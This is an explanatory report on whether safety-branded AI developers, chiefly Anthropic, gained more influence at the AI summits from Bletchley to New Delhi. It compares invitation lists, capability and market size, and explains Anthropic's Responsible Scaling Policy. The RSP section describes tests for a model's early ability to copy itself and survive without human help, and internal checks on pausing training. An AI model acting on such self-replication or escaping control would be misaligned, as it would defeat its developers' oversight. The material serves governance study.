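# Did safety-branded AI developers have more influence at the international AI summits than other firms?

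## The summits, the companies and the claim being tested

The international AI summits are meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Kingdom held the first in November 2023. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland will host the fifth in 2027. Company executives attend alongside heads of government, and companies have made public promises at several of the summits.

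Some AI developers justify their work by arguing that an organisation worried about the dangers of AI should build the most capable systems anyway, partly because doing so earns it a say in the rules. The summit series offers a test of this seat-at-the-table claim. If the claim is right, developers that present safety as their reason for existing, above all Anthropic and Google DeepMind, should have influenced the summits in ways that OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers did not.

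### The summits

The British government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. About 150 people attended. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the main text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which they acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Some of the countries and the frontier developers also agreed a plan for governments to test new models before release.

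South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, with the UK as co-chair. Safety now shared the agenda with innovation and inclusivity. Ten countries and the EU signed the main text, which the Australian government republished as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The most important outcome for comparing firms was a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, setting out how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in extreme cases, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later, and the UK government last added signatories to its page *Frontier AI Safety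 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Council of the European Union, in *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), described its scope as broader than before, covering AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the closing statement, the third main text of the summit series, but that the United States refused, as did the United Kingdom, which had started the series.

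India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further towards development and trade. The New Delhi Declaration covers seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI resources. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Companies also made two new promises, neither of which concerns catastrophic risk. They said they would publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and test those systems better in under-represented languages, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

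The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Office of Communications gave it two priorities: prosperity from AI, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The G7 summit that France hosted at Evian in 2026 is not part of this series but is another case for comparison.

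None of these texts binds a company. At Bletchley the governments said that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only "encourage[d]" them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. At Seoul the leaders "note[d]" the companies' voluntary commitments. EU officials classed the Paris statement as non-binding. The New Delhi endorsers described nearly every initiative they mentioned as "voluntary".

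A firm at a summit could therefore have influenced only wording, agendas and voluntary norms, and the value of that influence depends on whether governments later turn any of those into law. According to the chair's summary, several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course.

### The seat-at-the-table claim

Anthropic has published the fullest case for building frontier models on safety grounds. Fortune (2023) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because he wanted to build a more trusted model, and founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the strategy almost entirely in terms of research rather than influence over governments. It argues that some dangers may appear only in models near human level, that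 some safety techniques work only on large models, and that researchers need to watch how safety properties change as models grow. It adds that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, the proof will probably have to come from large models, and that access through another company's paid interface would not be enough for much of this work. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, likewise says that the company's ability to do safety work depends in large part on its access to frontier technology.

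*Core views* discusses governments mainly in its pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic wrote that if making advanced AI safe proves close to impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. This would achieve little unless governments listened, and *Core views* doesn't explain why they would.

The rest of the claim has to come from later and more scattered statements. Put together as an argument, it has four premises:

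1. Building frontier models brings access to governments. On its policy page in 2026, Anthropic described itself as having "a front-row seat" to a technology that is improving faster than most people realise. Amodei, in a June 2026 essay, went further and used one of the company's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, as his leading example of why the risks had become undeniable. A firm with such a model has something that officials need to see.
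2. Access brings influence. Days after Bletchley, in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), Anthropic hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, would guide other developers and serve as a prototype for regulation. A profile in CMSWire, based on interviews with Amodei, reports a similar hope that the company's growing heft will help him influence the industry's direction.
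3. Safety-focused firms use their influence differently from other firms. A commenter on the Hacker News forum, kouteiheika, quotes a passage on Anthropic's reasoning that calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the passage runs, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the ground to developers who care less.
4. A firm could not get the same influence without building such models. Of the four this has the thinnest support in Anthropic's own writing, since *Core views* argues the point for research and not for policy.

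The argument depends on all of these claims. If access comes from market size and not from model quality, the argument gives no reason to build at the frontier. If access brings a photograph with a prime minister but no influence, it does not help. If safety-focused firms lobby much as their competitors do, it makes no difference which firm has access. And if an outsider can have the same effect, the organisation could have had it without the danger of building frontier models. There is already an example of this last possibility. The governments at Bletchley backed a scientific report on frontier AI, and the British government chose an academic, Yoshua Bengio, to chair the writing group.

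Someone who accepts all four premises still has to weigh the influence against the drawback of adding another competitor at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged this tension in *Core views*, writing that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known attack on Anthropic's motives. After Anthropic publicised an AI-powered cyberattack in 2025, LeCun accused the people raising the alarm of wanting "regulatory capture", Fortune (2025) reported. He meant frightening legislators into restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. LeCun had a stake, since Meta released such models. His charge is also hard to test, because it presupposes that the safety-branded firm has influence and concerns only whom that influence serves.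 A summit text heavily shaped by Anthropic would fit LeCun's account as well as Anthropic's. Testing the charge would require checking whether the text burdened rivals more than it burdened Anthropic.

A more damaging criticism applies even if everyone at the company is sincere. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objected that the essay does not discuss anyone's incentives. Founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself will all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and Anthropic did not supply the long justification needed to claim that they will resist. Matuschak also asked how the company's actions would affect other labs, and how it would relate to governments. These questions are central to the claim because a firm that must keep raising money and releasing models to keep its seat at the table may end up wanting what the others there want.

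Anthropic's policy page lists laws it has advocated that would bind it too, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose transparency duties on large developers. This is only a partial answer, because a disclosure law adds little burden for a firm that already discloses.

### Which firms count as safety-branded

In this report, a safety-branded developer is one that publicly presents preventing severe AI risks as a main reason it exists, regardless of how it acts in practice.

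Talking about safety at a summit doesn't distinguish safety-branded firms from the others, because practically every firm did so at Seoul. The chief executive of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, spoke of aligning AI with human values, and xAI's supporting quotation came from its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks. Having a safety framework doesn't distinguish them either. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having approaches similar to its own. The remaining criterion is a firm's stated reason for existing. Anthropic easily meets it, having written in *Core views* that the need for safety research on frontier systems was a major reason it exists.

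Google DeepMind's leaders have spoken about severe AI risk for many years, so it belongs in the safety-branded group, but it is almost useless for isolating the effect of the brand because Google owns it. A minister who meets DeepMind's chief executive is also dealing with one of the largest companies in the world, which has data centres to build and jobs to offer. The British government's list of Seoul signatories has a single entry for "Google / Google DeepMind", and nobody can say whether Google or DeepMind earned the place.

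Whether OpenAI counts as a safety-branded firm is disputed. It has a safety mission, and at the Seoul summit its vice-president for global affairs, Anna Makanju, pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted the year before to manage safety. But some of its senior staff left to found Anthropic because they no longer trusted OpenAI's direction. Safety-branded firms did very well at the summits if OpenAI is counted among them, but the gap between them and other firms is much smaller if it isn't, so any result that depends on this choice deserves suspicion.

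That leaves Anthropic as the only relatively clean case. The test requires a small firm with a strong safety brand, and TIME described Anthropic in 2024 as the youngest and smallest of the frontier labs, with competitors that had more cash. But Google and Amazon were already significant investors in it, so two of the firms it is being compared with had a share in its success. By 2026 Anthropic claimed to build the world's most capable AI systems, and India was its second-largest market. Its presence at Bletchley is therefore better evidence of a safety brand's influence than its presence in New Delhi. With only one such case, there is no statistical way to separate the effect of the brand from everything else particular to Anthropic, such as its founders' personal contacts.

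### Access, imprint and influence

Much of the confusion about corporate power at the summits comes from conflating access, imprint and influence. Access means that officials invited, consulted or heard a firm. Imprint means that a summit text visibly matches what a firm had already proposed or practised. Influence means that the outcome would have been different without the firm.

The RSP shows how much access, imprint and influence can differ. In March 2023, in *Core views*, Anthropic announced a plan to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they could meet safety standards, and it published the RSP in September. On 27 October the British government published a paper on emerging safety processes that recommended "responsible capability scaling", which means setting risk thresholds and safeguards in advance. The paper's resemblance to the RSP is an imprint. Amodei's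 speech about the RSP at Bletchley shows access, but he gave it several days after the paper came out, so it cannot have produced the wording. Whether Anthropic had influence depends on what British officials would have written if the company had never existed. Earlier conversations with Anthropic might have shaped the paper, or officials and Anthropic might both have taken the idea from the same outside researchers.

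Political scientists who study lobbying have two methods that help here. Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each actor wanted beforehand. Place the possible texts on a line, and let $p$ be a firm's prior position, $d$ the text that governments would have adopted by default and $o$ the text they adopted. The firm's gain is then

$$|p-d| - |p-o|$$

Suppose 0 stands for no safeguards and 10 for compulsory government approval of every model. If the default was 1 and the text came out at 5, a firm that wanted 6 gained 4 points, and a firm that wanted 1 lost 4. Because the method looks only at positions and results, it picks up influence through private channels. But a firm that wanted 6 and never spoke to anyone also scores 4, so a high score can show that a firm was satisfied without showing that it was responsible for the result. The default is also a guess, and summit language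 is often so vague that it is close to every firm's position. At Seoul, OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks, so a promise to publish one required less of them than of firms that had none. The text was convenient for them, but that doesn't show that they wrote it.

Process tracing reconstructs the sequence of events in a single case from drafts, dates, meeting records and testimony. Some evidence can only rule an explanation out, as the date of Amodei's speech does. Other evidence would nearly settle the matter, such as an early draft containing a company's sentences or an official's account of where a paragraph came from. There is a partial record of this kind for the Paris statement. According to the Council's note, the European Commission showed drafts to member states' delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and the final version incorporated their feedback. This is decent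 evidence that governments influenced the statement. The note contains no comparable record for companies, which may mean that they had no part in the statement or that their part left no public record.

Process tracing can establish how something happened, which preference attainment cannot. But it depends on records that officials and firms often keep private, and on the memories of people inclined to overstate their own influence. The two methods are most persuasive when they agree, with a firm getting a text closer to its prior position and documents showing how the firm influenced that text.

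### Rival explanations for access

To assess a firm's influence at the summits, we first need to ask why it was invited. According to the seat-at-the-table claim, firms were invited because their models were capable. If so, invitations should follow the quality of a firm's models regardless of who is hosting, and a developer that falls behind should stop being invited.

Market size is the obvious alternative explanation for a company's influence at the summits. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) described how a forum on AI safety had turned into a venue for governments to strike deals with major AI companies. Nolan reported that Microsoft said in New Delhi it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. A government may well want to include a company with that much to invest, even if its models are second-rate.

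A firm's nationality and the host's politics could also determine its influence. Two Korean firms, Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed the commitments at Seoul. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) reports that in New Delhi the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced pledges from frontier developers together with "India's own innovators", among them Sarvam and Soket. Hosts also like signatories to come from different regions. The British government advertised the Seoul pledges as coming from four regions of the world, and highlighted Zhipu although China's government had signed neither the Seoul Declaration nor the ministers' statement.

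Personal fame can also lead to invitations. Elon Musk attended the Bletchley summit and afterward sat for a conversation in London with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. His AI company, xAI, was only months old, so its models are unlikely to explain either invitation.

Google fits nearly all of these explanations, so its attendance is almost no help in choosing between them. Companies and people that fit only some of them are more informative. Anthropic in 2023 had strong models but little money. Samsung was rich and Korean but hardly known for frontier models, and Musk was famous but had almost nothing to show in AI yet.

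## Who was invited, and whether model capability or market size explains it

Bletchley is the best summit for checking whether governments chose companies for their models or for their size. In late 2023, small companies still had some of the strongest models. The British government also ran the event in two tiers, so we can see which companies it picked when places were scarce.

### Two tiers at Bletchley

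The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme scheduled roundtables with a wide mix of delegates for the first day. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a "small group of governments, companies and experts", while his technology secretary met ministers from other countries.

The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance covers both days and has 40 names from industry. Only ten of them reappear in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement on model testing that came out of Sunak's session: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs the following week that Britain had drawn up a separate list for the second day and invited nine developers, according to the transcript of the Science,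 Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The two figures agree if Google and Google DeepMind count as one.

Some very large companies came to Bletchley without getting into Sunak's session. IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Samsung, Sony, Alibaba and Tencent are on the guest list but missing from the statement. Nvidia was worth about a trillion dollars and made the chips that most of the leading models ran on. Apple, then the most valuable listed company in the world, isn't on the guest list, though it may have declined an invitation.

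Among the guests, size made almost no difference to who got into Sunak's session. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies on the guest list, 18 of them larger established firms and 16 start-ups or scale-ups. If DeepMind is counted with its owner, five of the 18 established firms were in the session, as were five of the 16 start-ups and scale-ups. Size may still have mattered for getting onto the guest list, since UKTN noted that even the start-ups on it tended to be older and larger ones.

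Before the summit, Clifford wrote in a thread quoted by Tech Monitor that, because the event was about frontier risk, "it's appropriate that the company attendees are those building the most powerful models". This rule fits the second day much better than the first. The full guest list doesn't follow it, since it includes Darktrace, which sells cybersecurity, and Helsing, a German defence start-up. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that executives at medium-sized listed technology companies were frustrated because only firms with the largest models were invited, but Darktrace was itself a listed company of roughly that kind.

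### Comparing the firms

Testing the rule requires some measure of capability that doesn't come from the government that issued the invitations. One is Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated $D$ points above another should win a share of their contests equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

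LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) rated the June version of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1153, the new "Turbo" version at 1217, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at 1118. The 35-point gap between Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 means that Claude would have won about 45 per cent of their contests. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo both came out shortly after the summit, but OpenAI also ranked above Anthropic before it.

Other companies in Sunak's session were far behind on this measure. A copy of the 8 November ratings on Hugging Face (2023), a site for sharing models, lists Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model at 1013 and Google's PaLM chat model at 996. Google's model was just below Vicuna-7B, a small free model from academic researchers. Ratings from different dates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in dates is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 100 points.

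Arena ratings understate the capability of a company whose best model is still in training, and Clifford said that the summit was mainly about models due in 2024. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, partly corrects for this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks it, estimates $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations for GPT-4, $5 \times 10^{25}$ for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $1 \times 10^{25}$ for Inflection-2. Google and Inflection announced those models within about five weeks of Bletchley. The GPT-4 and Gemini figures are rough, but Google and Inflection were clearly working at a scale similar to GPT-4's.

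The table includes the nine developers from Sunak's session. It also includes two groups that attended only the wider summit: the seven giants, and five start-ups that were building their own models. A developer counts as near the frontier if it had a model rated close to GPT-4 or was finishing training one with at least $10^{25}$ operations. Microsoft qualifies only through its partnership with OpenAI. The sizes are approximate stock market values.

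| Developer | Size in late 2023 | Near the frontier? | Safety-branded? | In Sunak's session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Over $500 billion | Yes, through OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Google, with Google DeepMind | Over $500 billion | Yes, in training | Yes (DeepMind) | Yes |
| Amazon | Over $500 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Over $500 billion | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Start-up | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
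| Anthropic | Start-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection AI | Start-up | Yes, in training | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Start-up | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Start-up | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Over $500 billion | No | No | No |
| IBM, Salesforce, Samsung, Sony | Roughly $100–400 billion | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Tencent | Roughly $100–400 billion | No | No | No |
| Adept, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Imbue, Stability AI | Start-ups | No | No | No |

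All five developers near the frontier, two giants and three start-ups, got into Sunak's session. Of the 16 others, four got in. Size again made little difference among those 16, since two of the nine giants and two of the seven start-ups got in. Capability therefore predicts access to the session far better than market size does.

A few of the companies could be classified differently. Some of the best open-weight models were based on Meta's Llama 2, and LMSYS reported that they had come close to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model. Counting Meta as near the frontier would strengthen the result. Removing Microsoft, because it was using someone else's model, would weaken it slightly, leaving four successes out of four near the frontier and five out of 17 elsewhere.

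The table provides much less evidence about safety branding, because every safety-branded developer in it also had a strong model. Counting OpenAI as safety-branded, all three were invited, but we would have expected that from the strength of their models alone.

### Where the list came from

Britain chose the nine developers in about three decisions: it reused an American list of seven, added the French company Mistral, and added Elon Musk's xAI. The choice of these nine is therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions would be. Clifford told the MPs that the seven came from a list made in Washington. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) names the companies that gave the Biden administration voluntary safety commitments that July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. British officials called them the "White House seven".

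Clifford described the seven as "seven of the biggest companies most at the frontier of AI", which combines size and capability. Britain didn't include every signatory in Sunak's session. The White House had added eight companies in September, including Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI. Those five came to Bletchley but were not in the session. Perhaps officials thought the original seven were closer to the frontier, or perhaps seven was a convenient number for one meeting.

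The American choices go back to a smaller meeting, which offers the clearest comparison of 2023. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google (The White House, 2023). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wasn't among them. An official explained that the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side", Mollman (2023) reported in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited to its A.I. summit*.

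The first half of that explanation fits well, since in May 2023 Anthropic had one of the best chatbots in the world and Meta had no comparable product. The second half fits badly, because Anthropic had hardly any consumer business while Meta had billions of users. A young company was invited ahead of one of the largest corporations in the world, as the seat-at-the-table claim predicts. Meta joined the July list three days after releasing Llama 2, which also fits the capability explanation, although the negotiations over the pledges must have begun earlier.

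Sunak held a narrower meeting on 24 May, before he announced the summit. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they discussed risks that extended to "existential threats". Those three companies are exactly the developers that count as safety-branded on the broad definition. Microsoft, which had attended the White House meeting, was absent, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis attended for Google instead of Pichai.

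This is the best sign that the safety brand itself helped companies gain access. A prime minister who wants to discuss existential threats will naturally call people who already talk about them. But the same three would also have been on a short list of leading laboratories, and DeepMind is based in London. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, from the end of the summit, includes supporting quotations from only two company heads, Hassabis and Amodei. That may show that officials were closer to those two companies, or only that their press offices were quick to supply quotations.

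### Firms that fit only one explanation

Inflection is the most useful comparison for Anthropic. It was also a young company with a large model, but its main product was a friendly personal chatbot and it didn't present severe AI risk as its reason for existing. It was still on the White House list in July and in Sunak's session in November, so a developer could evidently get that access without a safety brand.

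Capability alone doesn't explain Inflection's access, because its founders included Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded LinkedIn. Officials would probably have taken their calls anyway. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023) reported that Inflection and Anthropic had together raised more than $1.7 billion in a few months. That was far less than Microsoft had, but no one could train a model near the frontier without a great deal of money. The two cases show that revenue and market power weren't necessary for access, but not that anyone with good ideas could get it.

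Conjecture, a London start-up founded to work on keeping advanced AI under human control, had a safety brand but no frontier model. It is on the Bletchley guest list but is not named in the statement from Sunak's session. One company proves little, but Conjecture's experience and Inflection's both suggest that developers got into that session because of their models rather than a safety brand.

An organisation could be invited without building a frontier model. The National (2023) reported that Sunak's session with the companies would also include academics and civil society. According to Axios, one of the three civil society representatives at the table was Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group that was critical of the large technology companies and had no model of its own. Civil society had few places compared with the nine developers, and the government could give those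 places to anyone it liked. Building a frontier model made an invitation much more secure, because the government could hardly agree a plan for testing GPT-4's successor without OpenAI.

Mistral's invitation is hard to explain by either model capability or market size. The company was a few months old, and its only model was small and far less capable than GPT-4. Clifford said it was invited because it had raised a lot of capital and because its focus on open-source models made it "an important voice to have at the table". The second reason suggests he wanted a balance of views on open-weight models, which were one of the most contested subjects at the summit.

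Nationality may also have helped Mistral. The governments in Sunak's session included those of Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The wider guest list had companies from all four countries (Canada's Cohere, Germany's Aleph Alpha, Japan's Sony, and South Korea's Naver and Samsung), but Britain brought none of them into the session. France's Mistral was the only developer there from outside the United States and Britain, and France was about to host the next full summit. Clifford didn't mention nationality as a reason, so this remains a guess, but neither Mistral's size nor its model explains why it was included and Cohere wasn't.

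Clifford explained xAI's invitation with a joke: "A little-known entrepreneur, Elon Musk, is the CEO." The company didn't announce its first model, Grok, until after the summit, so Musk's fame and his long record of warnings about AI probably explain the invitation better than model capability or market size.

Amazon is the clearest case of market size bringing access. Its own language models were not close to those of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it owned the world's largest cloud computing business, was investing in Anthropic, and was already on the White House list. Market size alone doesn't explain its access, though, because Nvidia had an equally strong commercial position in AI and wasn't included. The session's purpose was to agree on testing models before release. Amazon was more relevant to that purpose because it sold access to models and could make commitments about their release,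 while Nvidia mostly sold hardware to the companies that made them.

Neither model capability nor market size got Chinese developers into Sunak's session. Alibaba and Tencent were rich enough to belong there, but neither was in it. At least one Chinese company, Zhipu of Beijing, was catching up on compute, but it wasn't on the Bletchley guest list. Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu's GLM-4, released in January 2024, took $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, slightly more than Inflection-2.

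Clifford denied that a quarrel with Beijing had caused this. He told the MPs that Britain had always planned one session for "like-minded" countries with long-standing security ties, and that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. China's government did take part in the other track. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although Britain hadn't publicised this. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said during the summit that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions, according to a Reuters report in Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Developers with strong models therefore got access only if the host trusted their governments.

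Clifford also defended the selection as a burden on the companies invited. He wrote that companies with potentially dangerous systems "should be subject to greater scrutiny", while those with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. On this view, companies were invited to Bletchley partly so that they could be scrutinised. That supports the idea that building frontier models brings access, because a government has to deal with whoever is creating the risk. It gives well-intentioned developers no advantage, since a reckless company with the same model would be invited for the same reason.

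### Who decides what counts as frontier

Governments decided which companies to call "frontier" developers, so the finding that frontier developers got access could be true almost by definition.

Read strictly, the definition of frontier AI in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction covered GPT-4 and perhaps Claude. The government said that it had built on definitions civil society groups and companies already used, and that it was still working out where the frontier lay. Clifford and his fellow representative began talks with "a number of leading frontier AI organisations" in September, before officials had settled on what the frontier was.

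Some of those companies had been promoting the word "frontier" themselves. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which had its own entry on the Bletchley guest list.

Officials also used the label "frontier" rather loosely. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, issued by the UK government on 27 October, lists six such companies, including Amazon. All six had published their policies after a request from the technology secretary. Within a week, the chair's summary of the summit listed seven "leading frontier AI developers", with Inflection added. Neither list includes Mistral or xAI, although Sunak had both in his session. A company could thus be labelled "frontier" because officials had asked it for a safety policy, and the label then made its next invitation look natural.

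Kak praised the testing commitments but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Ekaterina Almasque, an investor, complained to Tech Monitor that leaving out prominent start-ups meant taking decisions without the people at the front line.

The Arena ratings and the compute estimates are evidence against part of the objection, because no government produced them. They put OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top in 2023, whatever officials called the two companies. They also support the inclusion of Google and Inflection, but not of Amazon, whose label does seem to reflect access it already had.

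But officials in the autumn of 2023 couldn't look up how much compute had gone into Inflection-2 or Gemini Ultra. They had to rely on reputation, trusted experts and what the companies told them. They invited companies that were reputed to be capable, and a well-connected company could build a reputation faster than it could build a model. Anthropic's reputation was deserved. It is harder to know how many developers with weaker connections officials underestimated.

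### From Seoul to Evian

For Seoul, the relevant list is the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It differs slightly from an invitation list because a company had to be willing to sign as well as welcome. All nine developers from Sunak's session signed. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the organisers followed Bletchley's invitation list, so the overlap comes partly from reusing an earlier list, as did the overlap between Bletchley and the White House list.

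Inflection shows how strong that inheritance was. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build the largest models. It still signed at Seoul two months later, though it should have dropped out if invitations followed capability closely.

The other seven signatories were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Cohere, IBM, Naver and Samsung had attended Bletchley but not Sunak's session. Britain had listed the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, under academia and civil society. Few of the seven were near the frontier, but they added Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China to the countries represented. The Media Leader's *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments* singled out the Chinese and Emirati signatories.

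China's position also changed. The UK government said that "top companies" from China had attended in person, although CSIS notes that the organisers again invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Zhipu could sign a public pledge without attending the leaders' session.

The Seoul list later became even easier to join. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, collects companies' safety frameworks on a page called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The page includes one from Magic, a small start-up working on AI for programming. Whether a company like Magic could join the "frontier" signatories depended mostly on its willingness to write a policy.

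The evidence is thinner from Paris onwards, and an invitation also means less, because the later summits were much bigger and had room for almost any company that wanted to come. Around the time of the Paris summit, techUK's *AI Safety Summit* (2025), a bulletin from the British technology trade association, listed companies working with the OECD on a new framework for reporting how they manage AI risks. They included Microsoft, Google, the Japanese companies NTT and NEC, and the Canadian software company OpenText. The last three were established businesses with a long history of dealing with governments, and none was a leading developer of frontier models. Companies from the host country also had a place in New Delhi, as they did at Seoul.

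Anthropic's invitations to these later summits could reflect either its models' capability or its size, because by the New Delhi summit it was one of the most valuable private companies in the world. The same is true of the lunch for technology executives at the G7 summit in Evian that June. An official would have chosen Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether selecting guests by market value or by the quality of their models.

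## How company safety policies entered the Bletchley and Seoul texts

In the texts that governments published around Bletchley and Seoul, the passages on company safety policies are the ones that most closely resemble a developer's earlier writing, in this case Anthropic's RSP. The British paper of October 2023 repeats some small details of the RSP, but officials also added demands that Anthropic had not made of itself, and much of the detail was gone by Seoul.

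### How the first RSP worked

Anthropic (2023) restricted the policy to catastrophes that a model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The company worried that people could misuse a model, for instance to make biological weapons, or that a model could act on its own against its designers' intentions.

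The policy groups models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 is for models that plainly can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought the other leading models of the time probably belonged there too. Such models might offer some information useful for a weapon, but either a search engine could also supply it or the model was too unreliable for it to matter.

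A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model. It admitted that this approach involved some "building the airplane while flying it".

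Each level has two kinds of safeguard. Containment measures cover the danger of merely possessing a model, since someone could steal it. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised security that would probably stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and that even a state would have to spend heavily to defeat. Deployment measures cover the model's use. Anthropic would release an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get help from it in causing a catastrophe.

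Training makes a model more capable as it goes along, so a developer that tests too rarely could pass a threshold without noticing. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as extra computing power, and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin. Suppose a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of $T$. The tests should then trigger from $T/6$ onwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below $T/6$, finds nothing, and doesn't test again until the model reaches almost

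$$4 \times \frac{T}{6} = \frac{2T}{3}$$

That is above the trigger but still below the danger level. This calculation holds only if the tests reveal nearly everything a model can do, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of a model's capabilities.

When a test triggered, Anthropic would check whether the next level's containment measures were ready. If so, it would apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it found that the model wasn't close to dangerous, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If not, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down access to its weights and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

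The pause therefore depended on Anthropic's judgement of its own tests, and most of the checks on that judgement were internal. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in Anthropic. A "Responsible Scaling Officer" would report to both every quarter. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

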